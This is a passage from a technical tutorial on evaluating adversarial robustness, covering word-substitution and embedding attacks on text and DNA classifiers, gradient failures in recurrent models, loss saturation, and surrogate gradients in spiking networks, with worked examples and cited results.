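Robustness to embedding changes also gives little protection against real word substitutions. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested this on BERT, a transformer, using the task of labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Under the paper's word-level attack, accuracy was 6.0% after ordinary training and between 6.5% and 10.2% after four kinds of adversarial training on embeddings. Training on the word substitutions found by the attack raised this to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 80.4%. Part of the gain was specific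 to that attack, since accuracy under three other word-level attacks was between 28% and 41%.

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, kept the embedding attack but restricted its directions. After several gradient steps, their method projects the change in each word's embedding onto the line towards the neighbouring word whose direction best matches that change. It then keeps only the largest changes. The result is easier to interpret because each changed embedding moves towards a specific word, though it may not reach it.

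### Budgets when embeddings can grow

The scale of an embedding is arbitrary, unlike that of a sensor reading, which has a unit. Multiplying every embedding in the DNA model by 10 and dividing by 10 in the next operation leaves the model's outputs unchanged for every DNA sequence. But the smallest cap that lets an embedding attack flip ACC rises from about 0.114 to 1.14, so at a fixed ε of 0.15, the rescaled model would appear robust.

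This can happen without anyone intending it. During adversarial training with a fixed ε, a model can reduce its loss simply by learning larger embeddings, which make the perturbation relatively smaller. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embedding v_k of each word k:

v̄_k = (v_k − E(v)) / √Var(v)

E(v) = Σ_j f_j v_j and Var(v) = Σ_j f_j (v_j − E(v))²

Here f_j is the frequency of word j in the training data, and the formula applies to each coordinate separately. Each coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training text. If the four DNA letters are equally common, their normalised embeddings are about 0.39, 0, −1.57 and 1.18 before and after the rescaling by 10. The attack perturbs these normalised values, so larger raw embeddings no longer help the model resist it.

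Normalising the embeddings fixes the unit of ε, but ε may still be too small to reach any other word. For film reviews, Miyato and colleagues used 256-dimensional embeddings and found that ε = 5 worked well for training. After normalisation, the root-mean-square distance between two words drawn at random from the text is about √(2 · 256) ≈ 23. This ε limits the total perturbation across a review, and the average review had 239 words. Even an attack that changed only one word would usually fall far short of an unrelated word. It therefore helps to report ε together with the share of words that have a permitted replacement within that distance.

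### Rounding to the nearest permitted word

An attack can produce real text by replacing each perturbed embedding with that of a nearby word. This replacement is also a projection, but onto scattered points, so a small perturbation usually maps back to the original word.

On ACC, rounding (0.05, −0.05, −0.05) to the nearest letters gives CCC, which the model labels correctly. The attack fails, although the model would have mislabelled ACG. The midpoint between C and G is −0.1, so a C must move by more than 0.2 before it rounds to G. Moving all three embeddings slightly further than that gives CGG, which changes the label but alters all three letters when one would have been enough.

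*Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* by Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022) addresses both difficulties. The attack works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and minimises

−L + α · Σ_t ‖r_t‖₂

where L is the classifier's loss, r_t is the change to the embedding at position t, and α sets the weight of the penalty (it isn't the step size here). The penalty adds up lengths instead of squared lengths, which favours changing a few tokens and leaving the rest alone. Each attack step works as follows:

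1. Move all the embeddings by gradient descent on this objective.
2. Round each one to the vocabulary embedding with the highest cosine similarity, meaning the one at the smallest angle to it.
3. If the rounded sentence is new, store it and continue from there. If it has appeared before, continue from the unrounded embeddings.

The attack keeps the unrounded embeddings between steps, so small steps add up until a token changes. If it continued from the rounded embeddings instead, a small step would round back to the same sentence, the gradient would be the same again, and the attack would repeat the same step indefinitely. The attack begins with a high penalty and lowers it only if it finds no error.

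The attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the language model GPT-2 from 94.8% to 0.4% on news articles and from 97.8% to 1.8% on Yelp reviews. The penalty discouraged changes but didn't cap their number, so these figures don't correspond to a fixed number of replaced tokens. The only firm limit was a minimum similarity between the original and changed sentences, scored by a separate language model.

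*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) rounds only to words from a list prepared in advance for each position. The list can contain plausible typos, dictionary synonyms and words with nearby BERT embeddings in the same context. On five-class Yelp reviews, with all three sources combined, the attack succeeded on 97.6% of inputs against BERT and 88.1% against an LSTM with an attention layer. It changed 4.3% of the words for BERT and 19.2% for the LSTM.

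An experiment from web search gives an idea of how much rounding can weaken an attack. In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to move documents up a search ranking by replacing words. They call their embedding search PGD, but they removed the clipping because it limited the perturbation and gave poor results. Their search is therefore gradient descent with three large steps and no embedding budget. The full method then tries synonyms close to the perturbed embeddings and keeps a replacement only if the document's rank improves.

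The full method succeeded for 96.7% of documents. A version that instead rounded every selected word to its nearest neighbour succeeded for 39.6%, but it also skipped the check after each replacement, so rounding alone may not account for the whole drop. The check clearly contributed a lot, because the full method still succeeded for 94.7% of documents when random perturbations replaced the gradient-based ones. With plain rounding, random perturbations succeeded for only 5.8%.

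### Searching over word probabilities

Another approach is to search over word probabilities. At each position, the attack keeps a list p = (p_1, …, p_m) with one probability for each of the m permitted words. The model receives the average of the words' embeddings weighted by these probabilities, Σ_j p_j e_j. The list represents a single word if one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, and a mixture of words otherwise.

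If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the averaged embedding, the gradient for p_j is the dot product e_j · g. A single backward pass therefore gives a score for every permitted word at every position. The attack adds a multiple of these scores to p and projects the result onto the probability simplex, the set of lists whose entries are at least 0 and sum to 1. For an unprojected list q, the projection is

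p_j = max(q_j − ν, 0), with ν chosen so that Σ_j p_j = 1

Suppose the probabilities for "good", "fine" and "decent" are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the attack step adds (0.4, 0.2, −0.4). The result, q = (0.9, 0.5, −0.2), has a negative entry. If only the first two words keep a positive probability, 0.9 + 0.5 − 2ν must equal 1, so ν = 0.2. The projection is then (0.7, 0.3, 0). The third entry is 0, as assumed, because −0.2 − 0.2 is negative. Setting the negative entry of q to zero and dividing by the sum also gives valid probabilities, about (0.64, 0.36, 0), but they are slightly further from q.

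In general, ν can be found by sorting the entries or by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. It may be negative. For example, (0.5, 0.2, 0) sums to 0.7, so ν = −0.1 and the projection is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

This search finds the harmful DNA letter easily. If A, C and G are allowed at the third position and the loss rises at rate 1 as the embedding falls, the scores are −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, so only G gains probability. Adding the scores once to a pure C, (0, 1, 0), gives (−0.2, 0.9, 0.3), which projects to (0, 0.8, 0.2). The search doesn't round between steps, so these small changes add up, and four more steps put all the probability on G if the slope stays the same.

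The attack must finally convert its word probabilities into actual text. It can take the most probable word at each position, or draw several texts at random from the probabilities and test each one. A mixture of "good" and "fine" may fool the model when neither word does, so the attack succeeds only if the final text fools the model.

Hou and colleagues built an attack, TextGrad, on this idea. A language model proposes replacements for each token. Besides the word probabilities, each position t has a probability z_t that the attack changes it, and the z_t must add up to no more than k, the permitted number of changes. The projection clips every z_t to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped values add up to more than k, it instead subtracts the same amount from each original value before clipping. This keeps the average number of changes within k, but the attack draws each position independently,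 so a single draw can exceed k and the final text needs to be checked against the limit.

TextGrad also samples texts during its search. At each attack step, it takes 20 texts from the current probabilities and averages the gradients computed at those texts. After 20 steps, it samples 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If none does, it restarts, up to ten times. Against BERT on film-review sentences, it succeeded for 93.5% of inputs. The success rate was 90.3% without restarts and 78.3% without restarts or sampling. A failure of the weakest version would therefore have been little evidence of BERT's robustness.

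Some attacks optimise unrestricted scores and convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, which avoids the projection but can make the gradient vanish. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) illustrates this with FinBERT, a financial text classifier with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Giving the original token a score of 20 and every other token a score of 0 puts about 99.994% of the probability on the original. Each alternative gets about 2 · 10⁻⁹, and the softmax multiplies its gradient by that number. An attack that starts there with ordinary gradient steps will barely move, even if a single replacement would change the model's prediction. The simplex projection doesn't have this problem, because it works on the probabilities directly.

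The same scores can select words without any mixtures. In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compute the score (e_new − e_old) · g for every synonym at every position and make the highest-scoring replacement. The score is the rate at which the loss would rise if probability moved from the old word to the new one. They then recompute the gradient and repeat, replacing up to a quarter of the words. Because the score is a linear estimate, it can be inaccurate when the new word's embedding is far from the old one's.

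### Gradient attacks and word-substitution search

Most evaluations of text classifiers don't use gradients. A typical substitution search estimates how much each word matters to the prediction, tries replacements for the most important words and keeps those that reduce the classifier's confidence. TextFooler takes replacements from words with similar embeddings, and BERT-Attack takes them from BERT's predictions for the word's position. The search runs the classifier on real text throughout, so it has no rounding error, but it can miss replacements that work only in combination.

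These searches are still a standard choice. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial text, uses TextFooler and three similar searches as its test attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) proposes extending BERT-Attack with PGD steps and a constraint on similarity of meaning.

Two studies each ran both kinds of attack on the same classifiers. The TextGrad study attacked BERT on film-review sentences, and *GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) attacked five DNA models on 26 classification datasets. Four of the DNA models are transformers, and the fifth, HyenaDNA, uses long convolutions instead of attention. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns into errors.

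| Attack | Type | BERT (Hou and colleagues) | Average of five DNA models (Luo and colleagues) | HyenaDNA (Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Search | 82.84% | 94.72% | 88.45% |
| BERT-Attack | Search | 86.44% | 99.00% | 99.75% |
| HotFlip | Gradient | 56.07% | – | – |
| TextGrad | Gradient | 93.51% | – | – |
| PGD | Gradient | – | 39.09% | 47.94% |

On the DNA models, someone who ran only PGD would have concluded that about 61% of correct predictions were robust, but BERT-Attack could overturn 99% of them. The search attacks may have had more freedom, because a limit on replaced tokens allows different changes than an embedding budget does, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that gradients are useless for DNA.

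On BERT, the success of the gradient attack depended heavily on its design. HotFlip, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each replacement, did much worse than the searches, while TextGrad did better than all of them. The fairest comparison is with a greedy search that used TextGrad's method of proposing replacements. That search succeeded on 87.8% of inputs, compared with 90.3% for TextGrad without restarts and 78.3% for TextGrad without restarts or sampling. TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per input, and TextFooler took 1.03.

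The best comparison for recurrent networks is an older one by Wang and colleagues, who tested their gradient-based synonym attack on LSTMs and convolutional networks, using 200 texts from each of three datasets. It was about as effective as most of the search attacks and about 20 times faster than the fastest of them. A genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best ones, was always the strongest attack.

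Since none of these attacks is reliably the strongest, an evaluation should run several under the same replacement rules and combine their results input by input, as AutoAttack does for images. If the perturbation set is very small, the evaluation can try every perturbation instead of running an attack. With 71 words and 50 permitted replacements for each, there are 3,550 ways to change one word. Changing exactly two words allows about 6.2 million combinations, which is impractical for a large test set.

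### Whether the changed text keeps its label

A single new word can easily change a text's correct label, while a small change to a sensor reading rarely changes the label. Attack-based robust accuracy is an upper bound only if every permitted change preserves the true label. Otherwise, the evaluation may count an answer as wrong when the classifier has correctly responded to a change in meaning.

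One example in the study by Sadrizadeh and colleagues comes close to this. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, which mentions that an amphitheatre called the Sultan's Pool stages rock concerts in summer. The second sentence says that most rock concerts take place there. When the attack changes "Most" to "Many", GPT-2 switches from "neutral" to "entailment". The new answer is arguably reasonable. In another example, the attack changes a Yelp reviewer's score for the food from 0 to 1, and GPT-2 changes its label from negative to positive. The new label is wrong, because the review still tells readers to look elsewhere for a tasty meal.

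Words with nearby embeddings can have different meanings. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two words appear in similar contexts. Rounding to the nearest word could therefore reverse the meaning of a review. Attackers try to prevent this by using embeddings adjusted to separate antonyms, or by filtering out antonyms with a dictionary.

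Such filters may not be enough to preserve a sentence's meaning. Hou and colleagues, whose TextGrad attack used an antonym filter, took 100 film-review sentences on which both TextGrad and BAE, a search similar to BERT-Attack, had succeeded. Four people labeled the changed versions as positive or negative without seeing the original label. Their labels matched the original for only 43.5% of the TextGrad sentences and 39.75% of the BAE sentences, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

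TextGrad reduced BERT's accuracy from 93.1% to 6.0%, a loss of about 87 percentage points. If only 43.5% of the successful attacks caused genuine errors, the loss would be about 38 points and the accuracy about 55%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and a search restricted to label-preserving changes might find other errors. But it suggests that BERT's accuracy on texts that keep their meaning could be far above 6.0%.

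Wang and colleagues got a much better result for SemAttack. People labelled 93.9% of the changed Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.6% of unchanged ones. Their test was easier, since participants chose between the true label and the attack's target label, which was usually the opposite extreme. Yelp reviews are also longer than single film-review sentences, so readers have more context.

A person reading a DNA sequence can't judge whether an edit should change its label. Luo and colleagues note that altering a single letter can have substantial biological consequences. The edited sequence might have lost the function that the classifier is meant to detect, in which case the new prediction would be correct. To count the new prediction as an error, an evaluator would need biological evidence that the function remains, or would have to limit the perturbations to changes known to preserve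 it.

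## Computing the gradient through a recurrent model

Each attack step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to every input in the sequence. Software returns such a gradient for nearly any recurrent model, but it may be zero, much larger for the last few inputs than for earlier ones, or computed from a slightly different model from the one under test. The attack then misses inputs that cause errors, so the model looks more robust than it is.

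### Backpropagation through time

A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, so its diagram contains a loop. Papernot and colleagues removed the loop by unfolding the network, writing out one copy of the update for each of the T time steps. This gives a feedforward network with T layers that share their weights, and the chain rule applies to it.

Take a network with the update h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b), where W and U are weight matrices and b is a vector of constants. Its last state responds to the input x_t at the rate

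∂h_T/∂x_t = J_T · J_{T−1} · … · J_{t+1} · D_t U, with J_i = D_i W

D_i is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of tanh for each entry of the state h_i. Each slope is 1 minus the square of the entry. J_i is the state Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of h_i with respect to h_{i−1}. The gradient with respect to an input contains one state Jacobian as a factor for each later time step, so there are none for x_T and T − 1 for x_1.

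In the three-step model, W = 0.5, U = 1 and b = 0. On the input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) every slope is about 0.96, so the derivatives of h_3 are:

- for x_3: 0.96
- for x_2: 0.96 · 0.5 · 0.96 ≈ 0.46
- for x_1: 0.96 · 0.5 · 0.96 · 0.5 · 0.96 ≈ 0.22

You can check an implementation against such numbers by changing one input slightly and rerunning the model. Raising x_1 by 0.01 should raise h_3 by about 0.0022.

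Software doesn't compute a separate product for each input. It starts from g_T, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last state, and works backwards:

∂L/∂x_t = Uᵀ D_t g_t, then g_{t−1} = Wᵀ D_t g_t

This is backpropagation through time, which training also uses to get gradients for the weights. It needs the states from the forward pass, so memory use grows with T.

Suppose the three-step model gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−h_3)), here about 0.549. If the true label is positive, the cross-entropy loss has a gradient of 0.549 − 1 = −0.451 with respect to h_3, and the input gradients are about −0.10, −0.21 and −0.43. All three are negative, so a sign step lowers every input by α.

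Some classifiers use more than the last state. The LSTM that Papernot and colleagues attacked averages its outputs over the whole review, so every state affects the loss directly and early inputs have a short path to the output. The backward pass adds this direct contribution to g_t at each time step.

### Vanishing gradients

The factor of 0.5 in the three-step model halves the gradient at every time step, and the slope of tanh shrinks it slightly more. For an input 100 time steps before the end, the gradient is below 10⁻³⁰, but a sign step still moves that input by the full α.

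When the gradient for an input rounds to zero, the attack can't move that input from its starting value, because the sign of zero is zero. The smallest positive 32-bit number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, but numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶ lack full precision, and some hardware settings replace them with zero. If the gradient halves with each time step it passes back through, it therefore reaches zero after roughly 126 to 149 time steps, and all earlier inputs stay fixed. This takes only 14 to 24 time steps with standard 16-bit numbers, and more than 1,000 with 64-bit numbers.

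In this particular model the rounding does no harm. Its state Jacobian never exceeds 0.5, so an input 150 time steps back has practically no influence on the label anyway. The dangerous case is a model that remembers an early input but has a tiny gradient for it. Changing the weight from 0.5 to 3 produces one:

h_t = tanh(3 · h_{t−1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0

If x_1 = 0.1 and all later inputs are 0, the state climbs to about 0.995 within six time steps and stays there. If x_1 = −0.05 instead, it settles at about −0.995, so the first input alone decides the label. But tanh is almost flat at ±0.995, so each further time step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03. After 20 time steps, the derivative of the last state with respect to x_1 is about 5 · 10⁻²⁵. A sign-step attack with a cap of 0.15 still lowers x_1 and flips the label. At around 30 time steps, the gradient for x_1 rounds to zero in 32-bit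 arithmetic. In a sequence of 50 time steps, the attack's gradient steps therefore change only the later inputs, which can't flip the label within this cap. The attack fails unless its random starting point already flips the label.

An L2 step fails much sooner on this model, because it moves each entry in proportion to its gradient. At 20 time steps, the derivative for x_20 is about 0.01, so nearly the whole step goes to x_20 and x_1 barely moves. But changing x_1 alone by −0.15 would fit an L2 budget of 0.15 and flip the label. Favouring late inputs is sensible for the original three-step model, where an L2 step puts 78% of its squared length on x_3, 18% on x_2 and 4% on x_1, roughly in line with how much each input matters.

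L2 steps also have numerical problems. Computing the norm requires squaring each entry of the gradient, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of any entry with magnitude below about 10⁻²³ rounds to zero. Attack code often adds a small constant to the norm to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 10⁻¹⁰ and the gradient norm is much smaller, the attack hardly changes the input.

LSTMs lessen the decay but don't always prevent it. At each time step, an LSTM multiplies the contents of its memory cell by a forget gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1. A gate value of 0.99 leaves 37% of the gradient after 100 time steps, while 0.9 leaves less than 0.003%. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this decay because researchers use input gradients to identify which readings a model relies on. They generated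 noise sequences with 100 time steps and 100 features, and marked each sequence's class by adding or subtracting 1 in a known block of readings.

When the block covered time steps 30 to 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of sequences correctly, so it must have used those readings. But its input gradients had an overlap score of 0.000 with the block, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the block came at the start, accuracy was only 53.4%, close to guessing, so the LSTM had not learned to use it. The middle block is therefore the relevant case for an attacker. The overlap score is a rough measure because it also falls when gradients are small everywhere. Ismail and colleagues also ran no attacks. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the experiment and found the same bias towards late time steps in an ordinary LSTM.

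### Exploding gradients

State Jacobians can also enlarge the gradient at each time step. Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020) explain in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* that unstable recurrent units have exploding gradients, while stable ones may have vanishing gradients. A large gradient can be hard for an attacker to use, even though it means that small changes have large effects, because it describes only a tiny neighbourhood of the current input.

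Suppose an entry of the last state always lies between −1 and 1, and its derivative with respect to x_1 is 1,000. That slope can't continue for more than 0.002, because the entry would leave its range. An attack step of 0.01 goes five times as far, and beyond the first 0.002 the slope may have either sign. The sign of the gradient is then a poor predictor of the step's effect. Shorter attack steps help with this. Scaling the gradient down, as training code often does to keep learning stable, doesn't help, because it leaves the signs unchanged.

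If the gradient grows by a factor of 1.5 per time step, it exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 220 steps and becomes infinite. Arithmetic on infinite values can produce "not a number" (NaN), which spreads through the whole sequence on the next forward pass.

### Loss saturation

The backward pass can fail before it reaches the recurrence. A classifier usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit z_j is

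∂L/∂z_j = p_j − 1[j = y]

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is −p_wrong for the correct class and +p_wrong for the other, where p_wrong is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. Every input gradient therefore contains the factor p_wrong, which is about e^(−Δ) when the correct logit exceeds the other by a large margin Δ.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17, and its term in the gradient becomes zero. The terms for the other classes survive until the margin reaches roughly 87 to 103, after which the whole gradient is zero and the attack stops changing the input. In a recurrent model, decay across time steps shrinks the gradient further. At a margin of 36.6, the loss contributes a factor of about 10⁻¹⁶, so a gradient that halves at every time step disappears after about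 73 to 96 steps instead of 126 to 149.

Large margins can arise without a deliberate defence. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found near-zero losses in many conventionally trained image classifiers, and noted that large weights alone can inflate the margin. Their best remedy was to aim the attack at the second most likely class. The loss for that class is large when the model is confident in another, so its gradient doesn't vanish. They applied this to the images on which the ordinary attack had failed, and gave the ordinary attack extra random starts so that both used similar computation. For a small CIFAR10 network with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD and from 28.66% to 9.93% under the one-step method.

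### Overconfident text classifiers

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* how much of a text classifier's apparent robustness can come from overconfidence. They divided a trained model's logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature far below 1 pushes the top probability towards 100%, and one far above 1 makes all the classes almost equally likely. Neither changes which class ranks first, so the same texts fool the original and rescaled models, and their true robustness is the same.

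The experiments tested three transformers on several datasets against four attacks that edit words or characters. The table gives the accuracy under attack for one of these models, DeBERTa, on sentences from film reviews. Its clean accuracy was 88.96%.

| Attack | Original model | Overconfident copy | Overconfident copy after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
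| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

For the last column, Raina and colleagues chose a new temperature that best fit the model's probabilities to a labelled validation set. They attacked this calibrated version and then tested the resulting texts on the overconfident copy. Nearly all the apparent robustness disappeared.

These attacks compare the model's probabilities before and after an edit, and the differences become hard to detect when every probability is close to 100%. PGD is a different attack, but it depends on the same small differences through the factor p_wrong. The same mechanism therefore applies to PGD, though the percentages may differ.

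Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Adversarial training with PGD on the embeddings raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 20.4% to 26.7%. Adding a step that normalised the gradients during training raised it to 64.5%, but accuracy fell to 25.2% after calibration, so the extra step had only made the model more confident.

Calibration worked less well on a copy with a very high temperature, whose top probability averaged 50.00007%. It lowered the copy's accuracy under DeepWordBug only from 32.2% to 31.5%. When Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature that made the attack strongest, accuracy fell to 22.0%. Underconfidence should affect sign-step PGD less, because a high temperature with two classes mainly multiplies the gradient by a small constant. The gradient keeps its signs unless it rounds to zero.

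Raina and colleagues recommended adjusting the temperature in every robustness evaluation. They also found a real but smaller benefit from using a high temperature during training. With a training temperature of 200, calibrated accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 21.4% to 31.5%, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) later examined the arithmetic more closely by attacking image classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one marked bubble, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability should have been about 3 · 10⁻⁴³, but it came out as zero, and so did the gradient. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a usable gradient. One network produced a zero gradient on the first attack step for all 1,000 images tested.

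Replacing cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits solved the problem. For a network trained on a harder set of marks, accuracy under attack at a budget of 16/255 fell from 64.7% to 0%. The paper describes its zero gradients as the first observed in undefended classifiers, although Lee and Chandrakasan had reported the same problem five years earlier.

The general form of this logit-margin loss is max over j ≠ y of z_j − z_y. It contains no softmax, so its gradient doesn't shrink when the model is confident. Another option is to keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits for each input. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies them by t/Δ, where Δ is the current gap between the two largest logits. The backward pass treats Δ as a constant. With t = 1, the ballot model's margin of 97.8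 becomes 1 and p_wrong becomes about 0.27. An earlier version of the method used t = 1 because it worked well in tests. Yu and colleagues derive a value of t that minimises a bound on the rounding error, and report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy or margin losses on three image datasets.

Rescaling the logits keeps the gradient from rounding to zero. With two classes, it doesn't change the direction of the exact gradient, but with more, it changes how much weight the attack gives to each wrong class. Higher precision is the simplest remedy, but even in 64-bit arithmetic, the wrong class's gradient rounds to zero once the margin exceeds about 700. Neither a new loss nor rescaled logits will restore a gradient that the recurrence itself has reduced to zero.

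SecML-Torch, a library for testing the security of machine-learning models, has a tutorial called *Defeating Zero Gradients*. The tutorial runs PGD with a different loss and plots the loss and the size of the gradient at every attack step, which makes it easy to spot a gradient that stays at exactly zero.

### Faults in the attack code

Other failures come from code written for training or deployment, where nobody needed an exact gradient for the inputs.

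| Fault | Typical symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated backpropagation | Gradients are exactly zero before a sharp cut-off in time | Backpropagate through the full sequence |
| Hidden state carried between inputs | The same input gives different outputs on repeated runs | Reset the state before every forward pass |
| Dropout left on | Outputs and gradients vary randomly | Switch dropout off, or average if the deployed model is random |
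| Non-differentiable preprocessing | The software raises an error or returns zero gradients | Use a differentiable substitute in the backward pass |
| Rounding inside the model | Gradients are zero or change sign between runs | Use higher precision or a differentiable substitute |

Truncated backpropagation saves memory in training by cutting a long sequence into pieces and stopping the gradient at each cut. The forward pass still carries the state across the cuts, so the predictions are correct and don't reveal the missing gradient. If only the last two inputs of the three-step model receive a gradient, the attack can't move x_1 and needs a budget of 0.133 to flip the label instead of 0.114. An evaluation at ε = 0.12 would then wrongly count the input as robust. To save memory without cutting the gradient, the software can store some of the states and recompute the rest during the backward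 pass.

State carried over from an earlier input can also hide an error. With ε = 0.12, the worst change to the three-step model's input gives h_3 ≈ −0.010, which is an error. If the model starts with the state 0.196 left over from the clean input, the same change gives h_3 ≈ +0.014 and the error disappears. Some monitoring systems carry their state from one window to the next, so an evaluation of such a system should fix the starting state and report it.

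The attack tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, puts the model in evaluation mode to disable dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. With recurrent models, evaluation mode can cause an error. In a PyTorch forum thread titled *RuntimeError*, someone attacking a recurrent model found that cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of fast neural-network routines, would run the backward pass only in training mode. According to another thread, *Been getting this error RuntimeError*, this is because cuDNN doesn't store the intermediate values needed for the backward pass when the model is in evaluation mode.

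Putting the whole model in training mode fixes this, but it also switches dropout back on and can change how normalisation layers behave. A safer fix, from the same discussion, is to disable cuDNN for the attack. The computation still runs on the graphics processor, though more slowly. Putting only the recurrent layer in training mode also works if that layer has no dropout.

If the deployed model really is random, the attacker should average the gradient over M independent runs:

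(1/M) · Σ_m ∇L(f(x + δ; r_m), y)

Here r_m stands for the random choices in run m. The noise in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, but each attack step takes M times as much computation. Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation.

Rounding in the preprocessing, such as storing a sensor reading to the nearest 0.1, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attack can apply the real rounding in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function in the backward pass. For the three-step model, this recovers the derivatives 0.22, 0.46 and 0.96. As with rounding to words, the attack must keep the unrounded δ between steps. The same substitution works for models that store their internal values as small integers.

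Lee and Chandrakasan tried smooth substitutes for common layers that have kinks, such as rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Accuracy under PGD mostly changed by less than one percentage point, so these layers rarely need special treatment.

Low precision causes subtler errors. TensorFloat-32, a format that speeds up computation on NVIDIA hardware, covers the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but keeps only 10 bits of the fraction instead of 23, so when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the remainder may have the wrong sign. According to PyTorch's documentation, recurrent functions can also give slightly different results from run to run on some versions of cuDNN. A sign step magnifies these differences, because a gradient entry that changes from 10⁻¹² to −10⁻¹² moves the corresponding input entry a full step in the opposite direction.

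### Substitute gradients in spiking networks

Each neuron in a spiking neural network has a built-in rounding operation. The neuron adds up its inputs over time in its membrane potential, which decays gradually. When the potential exceeds a threshold, the neuron emits a 1, called a spike, and resets. Otherwise it emits a 0. The output is a step function of the potential, so its true gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

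Training therefore replaces the slope of the step with a smooth bump, known as a surrogate gradient. A common choice is

g(u) = κ / (2 · (1 + (π · κ · u / 2)²))

where u is the distance of the potential from the threshold and κ sets the sharpness. A sharp bump resembles the real step more closely but vanishes sooner away from the threshold. At u = 1, for example, g is 0.092 for κ = 2 and 0.010 for κ = 20. The backward pass multiplies these values across layers and time steps, so errors in them compound.

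The trained model contains only the step function, not the surrogate. Lun, Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker may not know which surrogate the developers used. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that even reusing the training surrogate can make attacks ineffective, so it tries several surrogates on each input until one succeeds.

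In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let the sharpness κ vary. Their method tracks each neuron's average distance from the threshold during the attack, separately for each time step and input, and sets κ in inverse proportion to it. Neurons that stay close to the threshold get a sharp bump, while neurons far from it get a wide one that still passes some gradient.

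The attacks on adversarially trained networks used a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR10, where the network processes each image over four time steps, the training surrogate gave an attack success rate of 75.1%, and the adaptive surrogate gave 88.4% with the same update rule. A single well-chosen sharpness for all neurons, without adaptation, gave 84.0%, about two thirds of the gain. On real sequences from an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the adaptive surrogate raised the success rate from 35.4% to 49.1%.

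The largest gap appeared with parallel spiking neurons, a variant without a reset. Attacks using the training surrogate succeeded on 78.6% of inputs and those using the adaptive one on 98.6%, so almost all of the robustness left under the training surrogate was an artefact of the gradient. But the adaptive surrogate wasn't always the strongest. When the network encoded its input as random spikes and the attack averaged over that randomness, an older method reached 63.6% on CIFAR10 and the adaptive surrogate 62.8%, so an evaluation should combine several surrogates.

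These results bear on a dispute about whether some spiking networks are naturally robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) finds that certain undefended networks resist gradient attacks and have sparse input gradients, meaning that many entries are zero. It attributes the resistance to this sparsity and uses the size of the gradients to argue against gradient masking. But the size of a surrogate gradient doesn't show that it points in a useful direction, and a sparse one would hinder the attack whether or not adversarial examples exist. Attacks that use other surrogates or no gradients would be better evidence of robustness.

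Some spiking networks learn by sending error signals through fixed random matrices instead of using ordinary backpropagation. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) finds that attacks using gradients from this training procedure can be ineffective. Its hybrid attack instead computes surrogate gradients in a substitute network and uses them in the usual PGD update and projection.

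## Setting the step size, number of steps and starting points

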